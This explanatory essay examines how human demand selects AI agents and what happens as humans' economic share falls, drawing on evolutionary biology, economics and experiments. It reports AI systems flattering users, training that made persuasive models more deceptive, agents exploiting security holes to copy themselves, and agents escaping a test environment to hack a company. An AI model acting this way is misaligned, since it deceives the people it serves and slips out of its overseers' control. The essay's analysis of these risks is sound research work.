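# Human demand as a selection force on AI agents, and what happens as the human share of the economy falls

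## What does it mean to say that human demand selects AI agents?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task over many steps and chooses some of those steps itself. Agents answer customers, write code, book travel and place orders with suppliers. They come in many variants, and selection occurs when developers and buyers copy, fund and deploy some variants more than others. A variant's fitness is how much it is copied, funded and deployed, whether or not that is good for anyone. At present, nearly all the money, instructions and permissions behind agents come from people, so human demand, meaning what people ask for and can enforce, strongly influences which agents spread. How strong that influence is, and whether it would survive a fall in the human share of the economy, are questions for evolutionary biology and economics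 as much as for AI research.

Suppose a company sells two versions of an assistant that books travel, each with 100,000 subscribers. Both use the same underlying model, but version A is instructed to find the cheapest itinerary that fits the traveller's dates, while version B is instructed to give extra weight to hotels that pay the company a commission. Enough travellers notice the difference for A's subscriptions to grow by 5 per cent a month and B's to shrink by 10 per cent. After a year A has about 180,000 subscribers and B about 28,000, or 14 per cent of the total. The company withdraws B, moves its computers over to A, and builds next year's assistant on A's instructions and booking records, all of which it can do without anyone there having an opinion about honest travel advice.

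Internet Explorer is a similar case. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) recounts how Microsoft propped up the browser by requiring it for certain websites and preventing users from removing it. It still fell behind. Pages broke in it, people stopped using it, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Microsoft survived by copying the design of Chrome, the rival that had won the users. Its replacement browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology.

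### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Wherever all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and said explicitly that it could be cultural. He also didn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

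AI agents easily meet the conditions for selection. They vary in their weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds), prompts, tools and permissions. Heredity is closer to perfect than in any animal, since developers can copy weights exactly. Traits also pass on less exactly when developers train a new version from an old one or imitate a competitor. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. A lineage is a line of systems connected in any of these ways. Differential propagation means that some lineages gain more running copies, paying users and money for a successor than others.

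Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, which passes on copies of itself, from the interactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes the interactor as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that some replicators are copied more than others. In AI, developers copy weights and prompts, but customers encounter these only as part of a product, with a price, a brand and a firm behind it. A good model can therefore disappear when a badly run company fails, and a mediocre one can spread because it comes pre-installed on office computers.

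Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. Lewontin gives the example of a mould in which a mutant component outbreeds the normal one inside the cell, but cells that contain only the mutant die. Something similar could happen to an AI firm if its managers kept promoting whichever variant most increased usage that month, and those variants drove subscribers away over a year.

Lewontin remarked that biologists readily believed in the selection of units other than the individual organism, despite having almost no direct evidence for it. Similar caution applies to AI agents. AI systems satisfy his three principles, so the population of agents will change, but the principles don't establish how fast or in which direction.

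### How markets select without anyone intending it

The direction of selection depends on what the environment rewards, and for a commercial product the environment is largely a market. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists can predict which firms will last even if the firms don't aim at maximum profit or know how to achieve it. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended. He illustrates this with travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, some of the stranded travellers start up again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course.

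AI agents need customers' money to keep running. An agent may serve its users because its developers care about them, or because the developers stumbled on a prompt that users liked, and the market rewards both equally. If the money moved elsewhere, the population of agents would change even if no developer changed their mind.

Alchian's account gives two reasons to be careful about what we infer from survival. First, success is relative. The fastest runner wins a race even if every runner loafs, and an agent likewise only has to serve people better than its actual rivals do, which may not be very well. Second, luck matters a great deal. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs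 would still be playing. A product may also have lasted only through luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many products started.

Winter and Nelson (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, turned the idea into simulations. Their firms follow decision rules and search for better ones, by imitating others or by innovating, and the more profitable firms tend to drive out the rest. Two of their findings bear on AI. Success tends to feed on itself, since high profits make further success more likely, and an industry of equals tends to become concentrated, though less so when firms mainly imitate. And the process is only partly Darwinian, because firms also look for improvements on purpose and keep what they learn. AI developers do the same: they collect feedback from users and train on it. (Whether such deliberate breeding makes AI systems domesticated is a matter of dispute.)

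Selection of this kind does not guarantee that the fittest conceivable variant wins. In the 1950s Milton Friedman argued that economists could assume firms maximise profit because natural selection would weed out those that did not. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing this with simple models in his doctoral thesis and finding that the result depended on several assumptions Friedman had never mentioned. Similarly, the market may well favour AI agents of a certain sort, but how strongly depends on how many rivals there are, how easily customers can switch and how well firms can identify and copy what made the winner succeed.

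### Customers, principals and voters

People influence which AI agents are selected in three roles, one of which is as customers, who choose whether to pay for an agent. Their payments fund computing power and engineers' time, and their use of the agent produces data that its developer can train the next version on. Dissatisfied customers can leave, which is easy when several firms sell similar agents and hard when the agent holds ten years of a company's records.

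A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts and who can instruct or dismiss it. The customer is often the principal, but not always. An insurance company may buy an agent, a claims manager may instruct it, and a policyholder who can neither buy nor instruct it may spend an hour arguing with it. Principals grant agents authority in the form of access to files, accounts and other software. Hendrycks expects that companies will eventually give AI systems bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Principals can also narrow or withdraw that authority if they can see what the agent has been doing and can still manage without it.

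Voters influence which agents succeed indirectly, through the governments they elect. Governments can license a type of agent, make its developer liable for harm, buy it for public use or ban it. This process is slow, and it is imprecise because a law covers a whole class of agents and cannot easily favour one version over another. But it can override the other two channels. If the law bars an agent from hospitals, the agent loses that market no matter how much hospitals would have paid.

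How much influence a person has also depends on the channel. Suppose ten people have $1,000 to spend between them: one has $910 and the others have $10 each. The rich one accounts for 91 per cent of the demand as a customer, but has only one of the ten votes. A principal's influence depends instead on position, so one manager may choose the agent that ten thousand employees have to work with. Even if humans decide which agents spread, then, most humans may have very little say.

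### Income, wealth and final spending

If human influence depends partly on money, we need to distinguish income from wealth, and final demand from purchases of inputs. A person's income is what they receive in a year, and their wealth is what they own. Final demand is spending on investment or on goods wanted for their own sake, while inputs are bought to make something else. A cup of coffee sold by a café is part of final demand. The beans are an input, which the café would not buy if nobody drank coffee.

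*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI without any sudden takeover, cites consumer spending at around 70 per cent of US GDP and pay for labour at around 60 per cent, where it has stayed for over a century. Both figures understate the human share. The income that does not go to workers goes mostly to the owners of capital, who are also people, and people decide on nearly all investment and government spending. On any of the three measures, the human share today is close to 100 per cent.

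The measures could diverge, however. If wages fell to nothing while people still owned all the machines, the human share of income would remain at 100 per cent, though the income would reach far fewer people unless ownership were widespread. In another case, a closed economy with no government might produce 100 units a year. People receive 60 and consume them all, while entities run by and for AI systems receive 40 and invest them all. People would then account for all consumption but only 60 per cent of both income and final demand. Their share of wealth would fall each year because those entities would own all the new capital, but this change would not be visible in consumer markets.

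Human demand has less effect on which AI agents are selected as its share of total demand falls, even if people consume more and their standard of living rises. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people grow richer in absolute terms while their weight in economic decisions shrinks, and they warn that this prosperity could make the shift hard to notice.

### The central argument and its origins

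The case for thinking that human demand keeps AI agents useful to people, and for worrying that it may stop doing so, comes down to five steps:

1. AI agents need resources in order to spread: computing power, energy, engineering work, and permission to operate.
2. Human beings supply nearly all of these resources, as customers, principals and voters.
3. Human beings give more of them to agents that serve human wants than to agents that do not.
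4. Serving people therefore raises an agent's fitness.
5. If human beings came to supply only a small part of the resources, and the other suppliers did not reward service to people, this advantage would shrink.

The fourth step follows from the first three. The fifth is that a variant's fitness depends on its environment. Lewontin reports a test-tube experiment that shows this, using RNA molecules that multiply with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Over twenty minutes, that difference would increase the ratio of mutants to originals about 35-fold. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

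As people supply a smaller share of AI agents' resources, the advantage of serving people could shrink and even become a handicap. Let *h* be the human share of those resources, *g* the extra yearly growth that an agent serving people would have if people supplied everything, and *c* the yearly growth it loses to the effort of serving them. If the other suppliers don't care whether agents serve people, the net advantage is roughly *hg* − *c*. Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 10 percentage points and *c* is 2. The advantage is then 7 points when *h* is 90 per cent, 3 points at 50 per cent and zero at 20 per cent, and below 20 per cent serving people is a handicap. If *c* is zero, the advantage never turns negative, and if the other suppliers also value service to people, it may hardly fall.

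Hendrycks supplied the evolutionary half of this argument, but his conclusion is darker. He agrees that products in demand spread further and that usefulness helps an AI system win adoption, but he argues that appearing useful and being hard to switch off help too. Competition between companies and between armies would then favour agents with weak scruples, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. He expects the most influential agents to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For Hendrycks, things can go wrong while people are still paying for everything, because people reward the wrong traits or cannot see which traits they are rewarding. His case rests on analogy and on scenarios that he labels hypothetical. Lewontin's conditions do not by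 themselves imply that agents will be selfish towards people. That conclusion also requires the claim that the environment favours selfishness, which contradicts step 3.

The other half comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who write about institutions more than about individual agents. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people. On their account, people influence these institutions partly through explicit means, such as voting and consumer choice, but the larger part of their influence is implicit. Production depends on human workers, whose wages make them customers worth serving. Separately, states depend on their citizens' work. If AI replaces the workers, both kinds of influence weaken together, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks. Firms and governments are the main buyers of agents, so an institution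 that needs people less has less reason to select agents that serve them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the implicit part is hard to recognise, since nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody has measured how much of people's influence comes from it.

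## What does human demand select for in today's AI systems?

Whether selection makes AI agents selfish depends on who does the selecting and what they reward. Hendrycks expects it to. His critics reply that people do the selecting, as they do with dogs, and that dogs have become good companions.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich describe today's AI systems as domesticated because people control their reproduction, which is the usual criterion for animals. Dog breeders decide which dogs mate, while most house cats choose their own partners, so cats count as half-domesticated at best. For AI systems, reproduction means development, approval and release, and people currently control all three; GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself with small variations and competing in the wild.

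Domestication changes which traits spread. Owners kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, which has made many breeds meek and obedient. This satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions, yet the outcome is close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI systems undergo selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but his prediction of selfish agents depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. That is fair if we only want to know whether selection occurs, but the difference greatly affects which traits selection favours.

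Evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith compares evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully parents pass on their traits and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is some way from the textbook Darwinian case, because rival companies borrow each other's ideas, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers make large changes at once with at least some idea of what each will do.

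Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, as they note. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army that bred AI systems to be lethal would still have complete control over their reproduction.

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper in PNAS by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, makes almost the same distinction. In its breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, whereas in its ecosystem scenario, selection arises by itself in an open environment and human control erodes. Selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One example is Tierra, a sealed-off digital environment where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and where parasites evolve, as do parasites of those parasites.

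Müller and colleagues doubt that the breeder scenario is as stable as the comparison with dogs suggests. Farmers bred animals for traits like coat colour or the taste of the milk, which made no difference to whether the farmer stayed in charge. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because they have more of it. Imperfect control may make matters worse. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, any restriction on copying selects most strongly for whatever gets round it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues also argue that AI companies are not the only ones selecting, since anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if the original developer selected for docility, a platform that later adopts the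 model may prefer a version that holds users' attention or gets past filters.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he condensed into a commentary for PNAS in July 2026, Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still selective breeding. Medieval farmers developed their crops through thousands of separate decisions, with no central plan. If anything, he thinks, a variety of selectors makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type. He makes a similar argument about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues regard as moving towards an ecosystem. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on programming problems. People chose those problems, so people still decide what counts as success. Boudry also points out that chess computers have far surpassed every grandmaster without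 becoming harder to control.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems exploited security holes to copy themselves without authorization. They concede that this is not yet a product of evolution, but say it could lead to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts the point about testing but notes that dog breeders also had only behavior to go on, since they knew nothing about genes. He adds that a language model has no drives and will sit idle forever if nobody asks it for anything. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a similar argument from biology. Organisms must maintain themselves or die, so evolution has given them drives to do so, whereas a language model's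 goals come from whoever writes the prompt.

Some of Boudry's readers were unconvinced and pointed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents needed only competence at pursuing a task, not a wish to survive. The incident weakens the comparison with chess computers, which can only move pieces, but it isn't evidence that AI has gone feral, because a break-in is not reproduction.

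The two sides agree that people control most of the selection now, but disagree about how long this will last. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that nobody has defined in measurable terms when a breeder scenario has turned into an ecosystem, which makes the disagreement hard to settle. Most important for human demand, Boudry accepts that platforms may breed AI to hold people's attention, and compares them to tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He attributes the harm to people pursuing profit, not to blind evolution. If he is right, people could fully control how AI reproduces and still breed AI that is bad for them.

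Some of this breeding takes place before any customer is involved. Suppose a company tests a new model, finds that it does not reliably stay within the limits its developers set, and cancels the release. The company has rejected a variant for being hard to control, as in domestication, but it might still build its next models on the same base model (the underlying model before its final stages of training). The variant's lineage would then continue, and later models might inherit whatever in the base contributed to the problem.

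### Paying for accuracy and paying by the token

Once an agent is on the market, people select for what they pay for, which may differ from what they want. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated a small market of 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task.

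In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). An agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If its balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude reworded the prompts. It was told to introduce variation but not which changes would be profitable. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know that they were in a market, so none could have been following a strategy.

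In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right four times out of five to break even. In the other, mistakes cost nothing but each token that the agent wrote cost 1 unit, so it broke even at 100 tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of words by which AI companies usually bill their customers.) The researchers also ran a neutral version without any money. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of other agents, also picked at random. They ran all three versions ten times, with these average results:

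| Version | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens per answer in round 1 | Tokens per answer in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The market that charged for tokens ended up with agents that were nearly always wrong, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Claude is better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, which takes tokens, so charging for them eliminated the agents that showed their working and, with them, nearly all the right answers. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral version, so it comes from the model and not from the market. The surviving prompts included instructions like "Double-check your calculations" in the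 accuracy market and "Silence is mandatory" in the token market.

The neutral version separates the effects of selection from those of rewording. Accuracy rose there too, from 38 to 67 per cent, without being selected for. With only ten runs this could be chance, but Claude may also tend to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them. Some of the rise to 94 per cent in the accuracy market may have the same cause. That tendency can't explain the collapse in the token market, which went in the opposite direction. Selection was also strongest in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version. Even at the end, the average agent was spending 160 tokens to earn 100 units, so the selection pressure had not eased.

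One objection is that a real firm would take its business elsewhere if it received wrong sums nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where someone verifies the work. They tested only one model on one kind of task, and did not try a market that priced accuracy and tokens together. But token costs put pressure on nearly every AI system, and in many kinds of work nobody checks the output or nobody can. A firm would soon notice bad arithmetic, but it might not notice that an agent summarising 400 pages of contracts had become cheaper because it now skimmed the last 300.

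### Winning buyers, votes and attention

Customers can also choose between agents directly, by comparing what each has produced. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train models on such choices. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom read two competing messages and chose one. The simpler training method trained the model to write more like the messages that the majority preferred. The fuller one also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful throughout. GPT-4o then compared the models' messages with the source material and flagged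 falsehoods and other harms.

These results are for the fuller method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above the 50 per cent expected from an even match.

| Setting | Model | Gain with the audience | Messages with falsehoods, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
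| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Training made the harm worse in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm. The exception was falsehood in Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more truthful. The falsehoods were often small. One pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing in Quetta put the death toll at 80, when the source article had reported at least 78.

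The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run where deception rose by 14 per cent, sales rose by 5.9 points and the share of deceptive pitches went from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. Even if every additional deceptive pitch had won a buyer whom an honest pitch would have lost, that would explain only about a third of a point, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Qwen's sales pitches also became more deceptive while hardly selling any better. Deception may therefore have been more a by-product of training a model to sound persuasive than a way to win sales, much as wrong answers were a by-product of saving tokens. However, the detector may have missed subtler exaggeration. The simpler method produced a pitch that described the same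 watch case as having "high-quality materials", which is hard to call either true or false.

The audiences in these experiments were language models, whose tastes may not match people's. To check, El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained version of Llama and one by the untrained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, so the training made the descriptions more appealing to people as well. Nobody bought anything, so the experiment couldn't measure whether buyers would have been happy with the products. Neither the people nor the simulated audiences learned which claims were false.

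### Pleasing people and benefiting them

A developer can go wrong by paying too much attention to real users' immediate reactions, even though these users come back the next day and so should be harder to fool. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which it released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company was concerned about users' mental health and emotional reliance on the model. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

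In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, as quoted by Willison, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company also promised there to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. People often make this error when they manage by a measurable stand-in for what they want. Heylighen compares it to schools that teach to the test, which raises scores but worsens understanding.

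What people pay for, what they immediately approve of and what benefits them can be three different things. A woman might ask her AI assistant whether to put her savings into a café. The assistant calls the plan inspired, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. She renews her subscription every month, mainly because the assistant is good at drafting emails. She would have benefited from hearing that two cafés had already failed on the same street. The developer can see the thumbs-up and the renewals but not the café's accounts, and if the café closes two years later, nobody will connect the closure to that conversation.

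If the developer trains on approval, it will select for assistants that praise business plans. If it trains on renewals, it will select for assistants that write good emails, and the quality of their business advice will hardly matter. The woman's demand drives the selection in both cases, and neither policy involves any ill will towards her. Targeting accuracy is how reliably people reward the agents that serve them and withhold rewards from the others. When it is low, some of the advantage that should go to useful agents goes to agents that are merely pleasant.

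Longer experience of a product does not always remove the ambiguity. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and the company soon responded by restoring the model for paying subscribers. We can't conclude that the protesters wanted flattery, because the April update was long gone by then. They may have valued a model that really did help them, or they may have become dependent on it in the way that had worried OpenAI in the spring. A company would see the same demand in either case.

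### How markets and regulators correct mistakes

The experiments leave out most of what normally keeps sellers honest, so they don't show that human demand selects mainly for deception and flattery. A shopper who orders a silicone watch case and receives a plastic one can return it, write a bad review and avoid the seller in future. The seller may also be breaking the law, since the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, as El and Zou point out. OpenAI began to remove the GPT-4o update after three days. By then its behaviour was a big story, and Willison had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

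Aviation shows how well such corrections can work. Hendrycks acknowledges that flying has become much safer despite hard competition between airlines. Boudry and Friederich would credit that competition with part of the improvement. Passengers care about safety, airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident, and regulators set standards that all airlines must meet. A lapse can ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has a similar history. Early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards, but nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy per unit generated.

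Correction works when the harm is visible, arrives soon and has an obvious source. A plane crash is hard to overlook, and everyone knows which airline was flying the plane. The three settings in El and Zou's experiment differ a good deal on these conditions. The shopper finds out about the silicone when the parcel arrives. A voter may learn only after the election that a candidate's statement was false, and must then wait years for the next election. Someone who reads in a post that a bombing killed 80 people will probably never learn that the source gave a different figure, and so has no reason to stop reading posts from that account.

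Boudry and Friederich recognise two further reasons why AI may be harder to correct than aircraft. An aircraft does one job and can fail in ways engineers understand, while a general-purpose AI system does thousands of jobs, and regulators can't list all the ways each might go wrong. AI systems are also opaque even to the people who build them. Boudry and Friederich don't think this opacity stops people from guiding selection, since breeders managed for millennia without understanding heredity. Some of the breeders' crops did turn out to be poisonous, however, including several varieties of potato.

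Repeat purchases select against products whose harm customers notice quickly, but they favor addictive ones. Growers soon stop planting potatoes that make people ill. Cigarettes do their damage over decades, and customers keep buying them. An assistant that agrees with everything its user says could fall into either category. Some people tire of flattery within a week and cancel. If users stay, a developer can't tell from renewals alone whether the assistant helps them or only makes them feel better, and needs other evidence to find out.

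## Do markets serve people or purchasing power?

Customers can reward a good product or abandon a bad one only if they have purchasing power, meaning money to spend. A market does not respond to what people want if they cannot pay for it. Some of the best evidence of how much this matters comes from medicine, where researchers can count both the people who have a disease and the drugs that companies develop for it.

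A neglected disease is one that mainly affects people too poor to be a profitable market for its treatment. Sleeping sickness, river blindness and leprosy are examples, and many definitions add malaria and tuberculosis. Suppose that research for a new drug costs $500 million, whatever the disease. One disease has 1 million patients who can each pay $1,000, so the market is worth $1 billion and a company can recover its costs. Another has 50 million patients who can each pay $2, so the market is worth $100 million and the company would lose $400 million even if the pills cost nothing to make. The company will develop the drug for the smaller group, even if it has no prejudice against the larger one. If someone else added $8 per patient, the second drug would break even.

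### The missing drugs

Between 1975 and 1999, companies brought 1,393 drugs with new active ingredients to market. Only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis (Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues, *Drug development for neglected diseases*, 2002). A drug for cancer or a disorder of the nervous system was 13 times as likely to reach the market as one for a neglected disease.

Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013), in *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)*, counted 850 new products of all kinds in the next decade, of which 37, or 4 per cent, were for neglected diseases. Of these, 25 were existing drugs in a new form or for a new use, eight were vaccines or other biological products, and four were new chemical entities, three for malaria and one for diarrhoeal disease. According to Infection Control Today, there were 336 new chemical entities for all diseases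 in those years, so neglected diseases again accounted for about 1 per cent of them. The neglected diseases caused 11 per cent of the world's burden of illness, measured in years of healthy life lost.

Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026) reports that 13 of the more than 1,000 new chemical entities approved in the United States since 2008 were for neglected diseases. The three counts use slightly different definitions of these diseases, but the share is close to 1 per cent in each.

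### How invention follows the money

The counts do not prove that money is the reason, since neglected diseases might be harder to treat. Economists have studied the influence of money more directly in research on induced innovation, inventors' tendency to work on whatever they expect to be profitable. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, give the example of air conditioners. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model sold by the American retailer Sears became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s it became much more efficient but hardly cheaper, apparently because energy had become expensive.

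In Acemoglu and Linn's model, a disease can attract no research at all. The company with the best drug earns a yearly profit *π* until a rival brings out a better one. If finding a better drug costs *K* on average and investors could earn interest *r* elsewhere, companies join the search until new drugs arrive at a rate of *π*/*K* − *r* per year. If *K* is $500 million and *r* is 5 per cent, a disease whose best drug earns a profit of $100 million a year gets a new drug about every seven years, and one whose best drug earns $200 million gets one about every three years. At $25 million or less, nobody does any research, however many people are ill.

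Testing this is difficult because a good drug creates its own market, so large markets and many new drugs would go together even if money had no influence on research. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by studying the ageing of the American baby boomers, which shrank the market for drugs that young people take and expanded the market for drugs that the middle-aged take, for reasons unrelated to science. Approvals of new drugs shifted in the same direction. A 1 per cent increase in the potential market, as predicted from the size and incomes of each age group, came with 4 to 6 per cent more drugs with a new active ingredient. Actual sales rose by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual sales.

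Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much weaker response. They used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 to estimate what drugs in each class earn over their lifetimes, and compared this with the number of new chemical entities in the class. They used population, national income and deaths from each disease to isolate the part of the market that the drugs had not created. A 10 per cent larger market led to only 2.3 per cent more new drugs. One extra drug required about $2.5 billion in extra revenue over its lifetime, equivalent to $203 million a year for twenty years. This is roughly consistent with accounting figures, which put development costs at $800 million to $1 billion and production, distribution and marketing at about half of revenue.

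Dubois and colleagues compare their estimate of 0.23 with Acemoglu and Linn's 4, and object that so large a response would mean that inventing gets cheaper the more companies invent. The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because the 4 is for potential markets. Acemoglu and Linn's estimate for actual sales is about 1. Even so, if a market became ten times as large, an estimate of 1 would imply about ten times as many new drugs, while 0.23 would imply only 1.7 times as many. The response may be weaker because competition lowers prices in large markets and companies have already made the easier discoveries.

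Neither study covered the markets for neglected diseases. Acemoglu and Linn relied mainly on American data, and the 14 countries in the other study include none in Africa. Extending the estimate of 0.23 to those markets would be a mistake, because it implies that a market a hundredth of the size would still attract about a third as many new drugs. Diseases such as sleeping sickness have attracted fewer than that, which fits better with a minimum market size below which companies do no research.

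The introduction of Medicare Part D in the United States comes closer to separating the effect of money from that of need. The programme subsidised prescription drugs for elderly and disabled people, many of whom had been uninsured. They were no sicker than before, but they could now pay, and companies began testing more treatments for them. According to Dubois and colleagues, the economists Blume-Kohout and Sood found that early-stage clinical trials rose by 2.8 per cent for each 1 per cent that the programme added to the size of a market. Many such trials fail, so the number of useful drugs may have grown by much less.

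### Eflornithine

Companies can also abandon a drug that works. Tsetse flies spread the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. The parasite eventually enters the brain and, without treatment, nearly always kills the patient. For decades the main treatment for the late stage was melarsoprol, an arsenic compound that killed about one in twenty of the patients who received it.

In the 1970s, researchers at the drug company Merrell developed eflornithine as a possible cancer treatment. It worked poorly against cancer but well against the West African form of sleeping sickness. It revived so many comatose patients that people called it the resurrection drug, and US regulators approved it for sleeping sickness in 1990. But the patients lived mostly in poor villages in central Africa. The manufacturer stopped making the drug in the mid-1990s, and doctors went back to using an arsenic-based drug.

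Eflornithine also slows hair growth. In 2000 US regulators approved Vaniqa, an eflornithine cream developed by Bristol-Myers Squibb and Gillette for women with unwanted facial hair. There was now a paying market for the ingredient. Médecins Sans Frontières and the World Health Organization had been campaigning for a new supply of the injectable form, and the cream made the lack of one very embarrassing. In 2001 Aventis, which had inherited the drug, agreed to donate it for five years.

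The patients' need hardly influenced any of this. Companies developed eflornithine for the cancer drug market, stopped making it when that market failed to materialise, and started again when wealthier customers wanted it in a face cream. But they could have sold the cream for years without making any injections, and it took a public campaign to get them to donate the drug to patients.

### Paying on behalf of patients

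Altruistic demand is one party's spending on the wants of another who cannot pay. For example, governments and charities provide most of the money for research on neglected diseases. Total funding was $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak, according to the annual G-FINDER survey, reported in Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). Governments gave 63 per cent of the total. The Gates Foundation gave 83 per cent of the philanthropic money, so most charitable spending in this field depends on one foundation's priorities.

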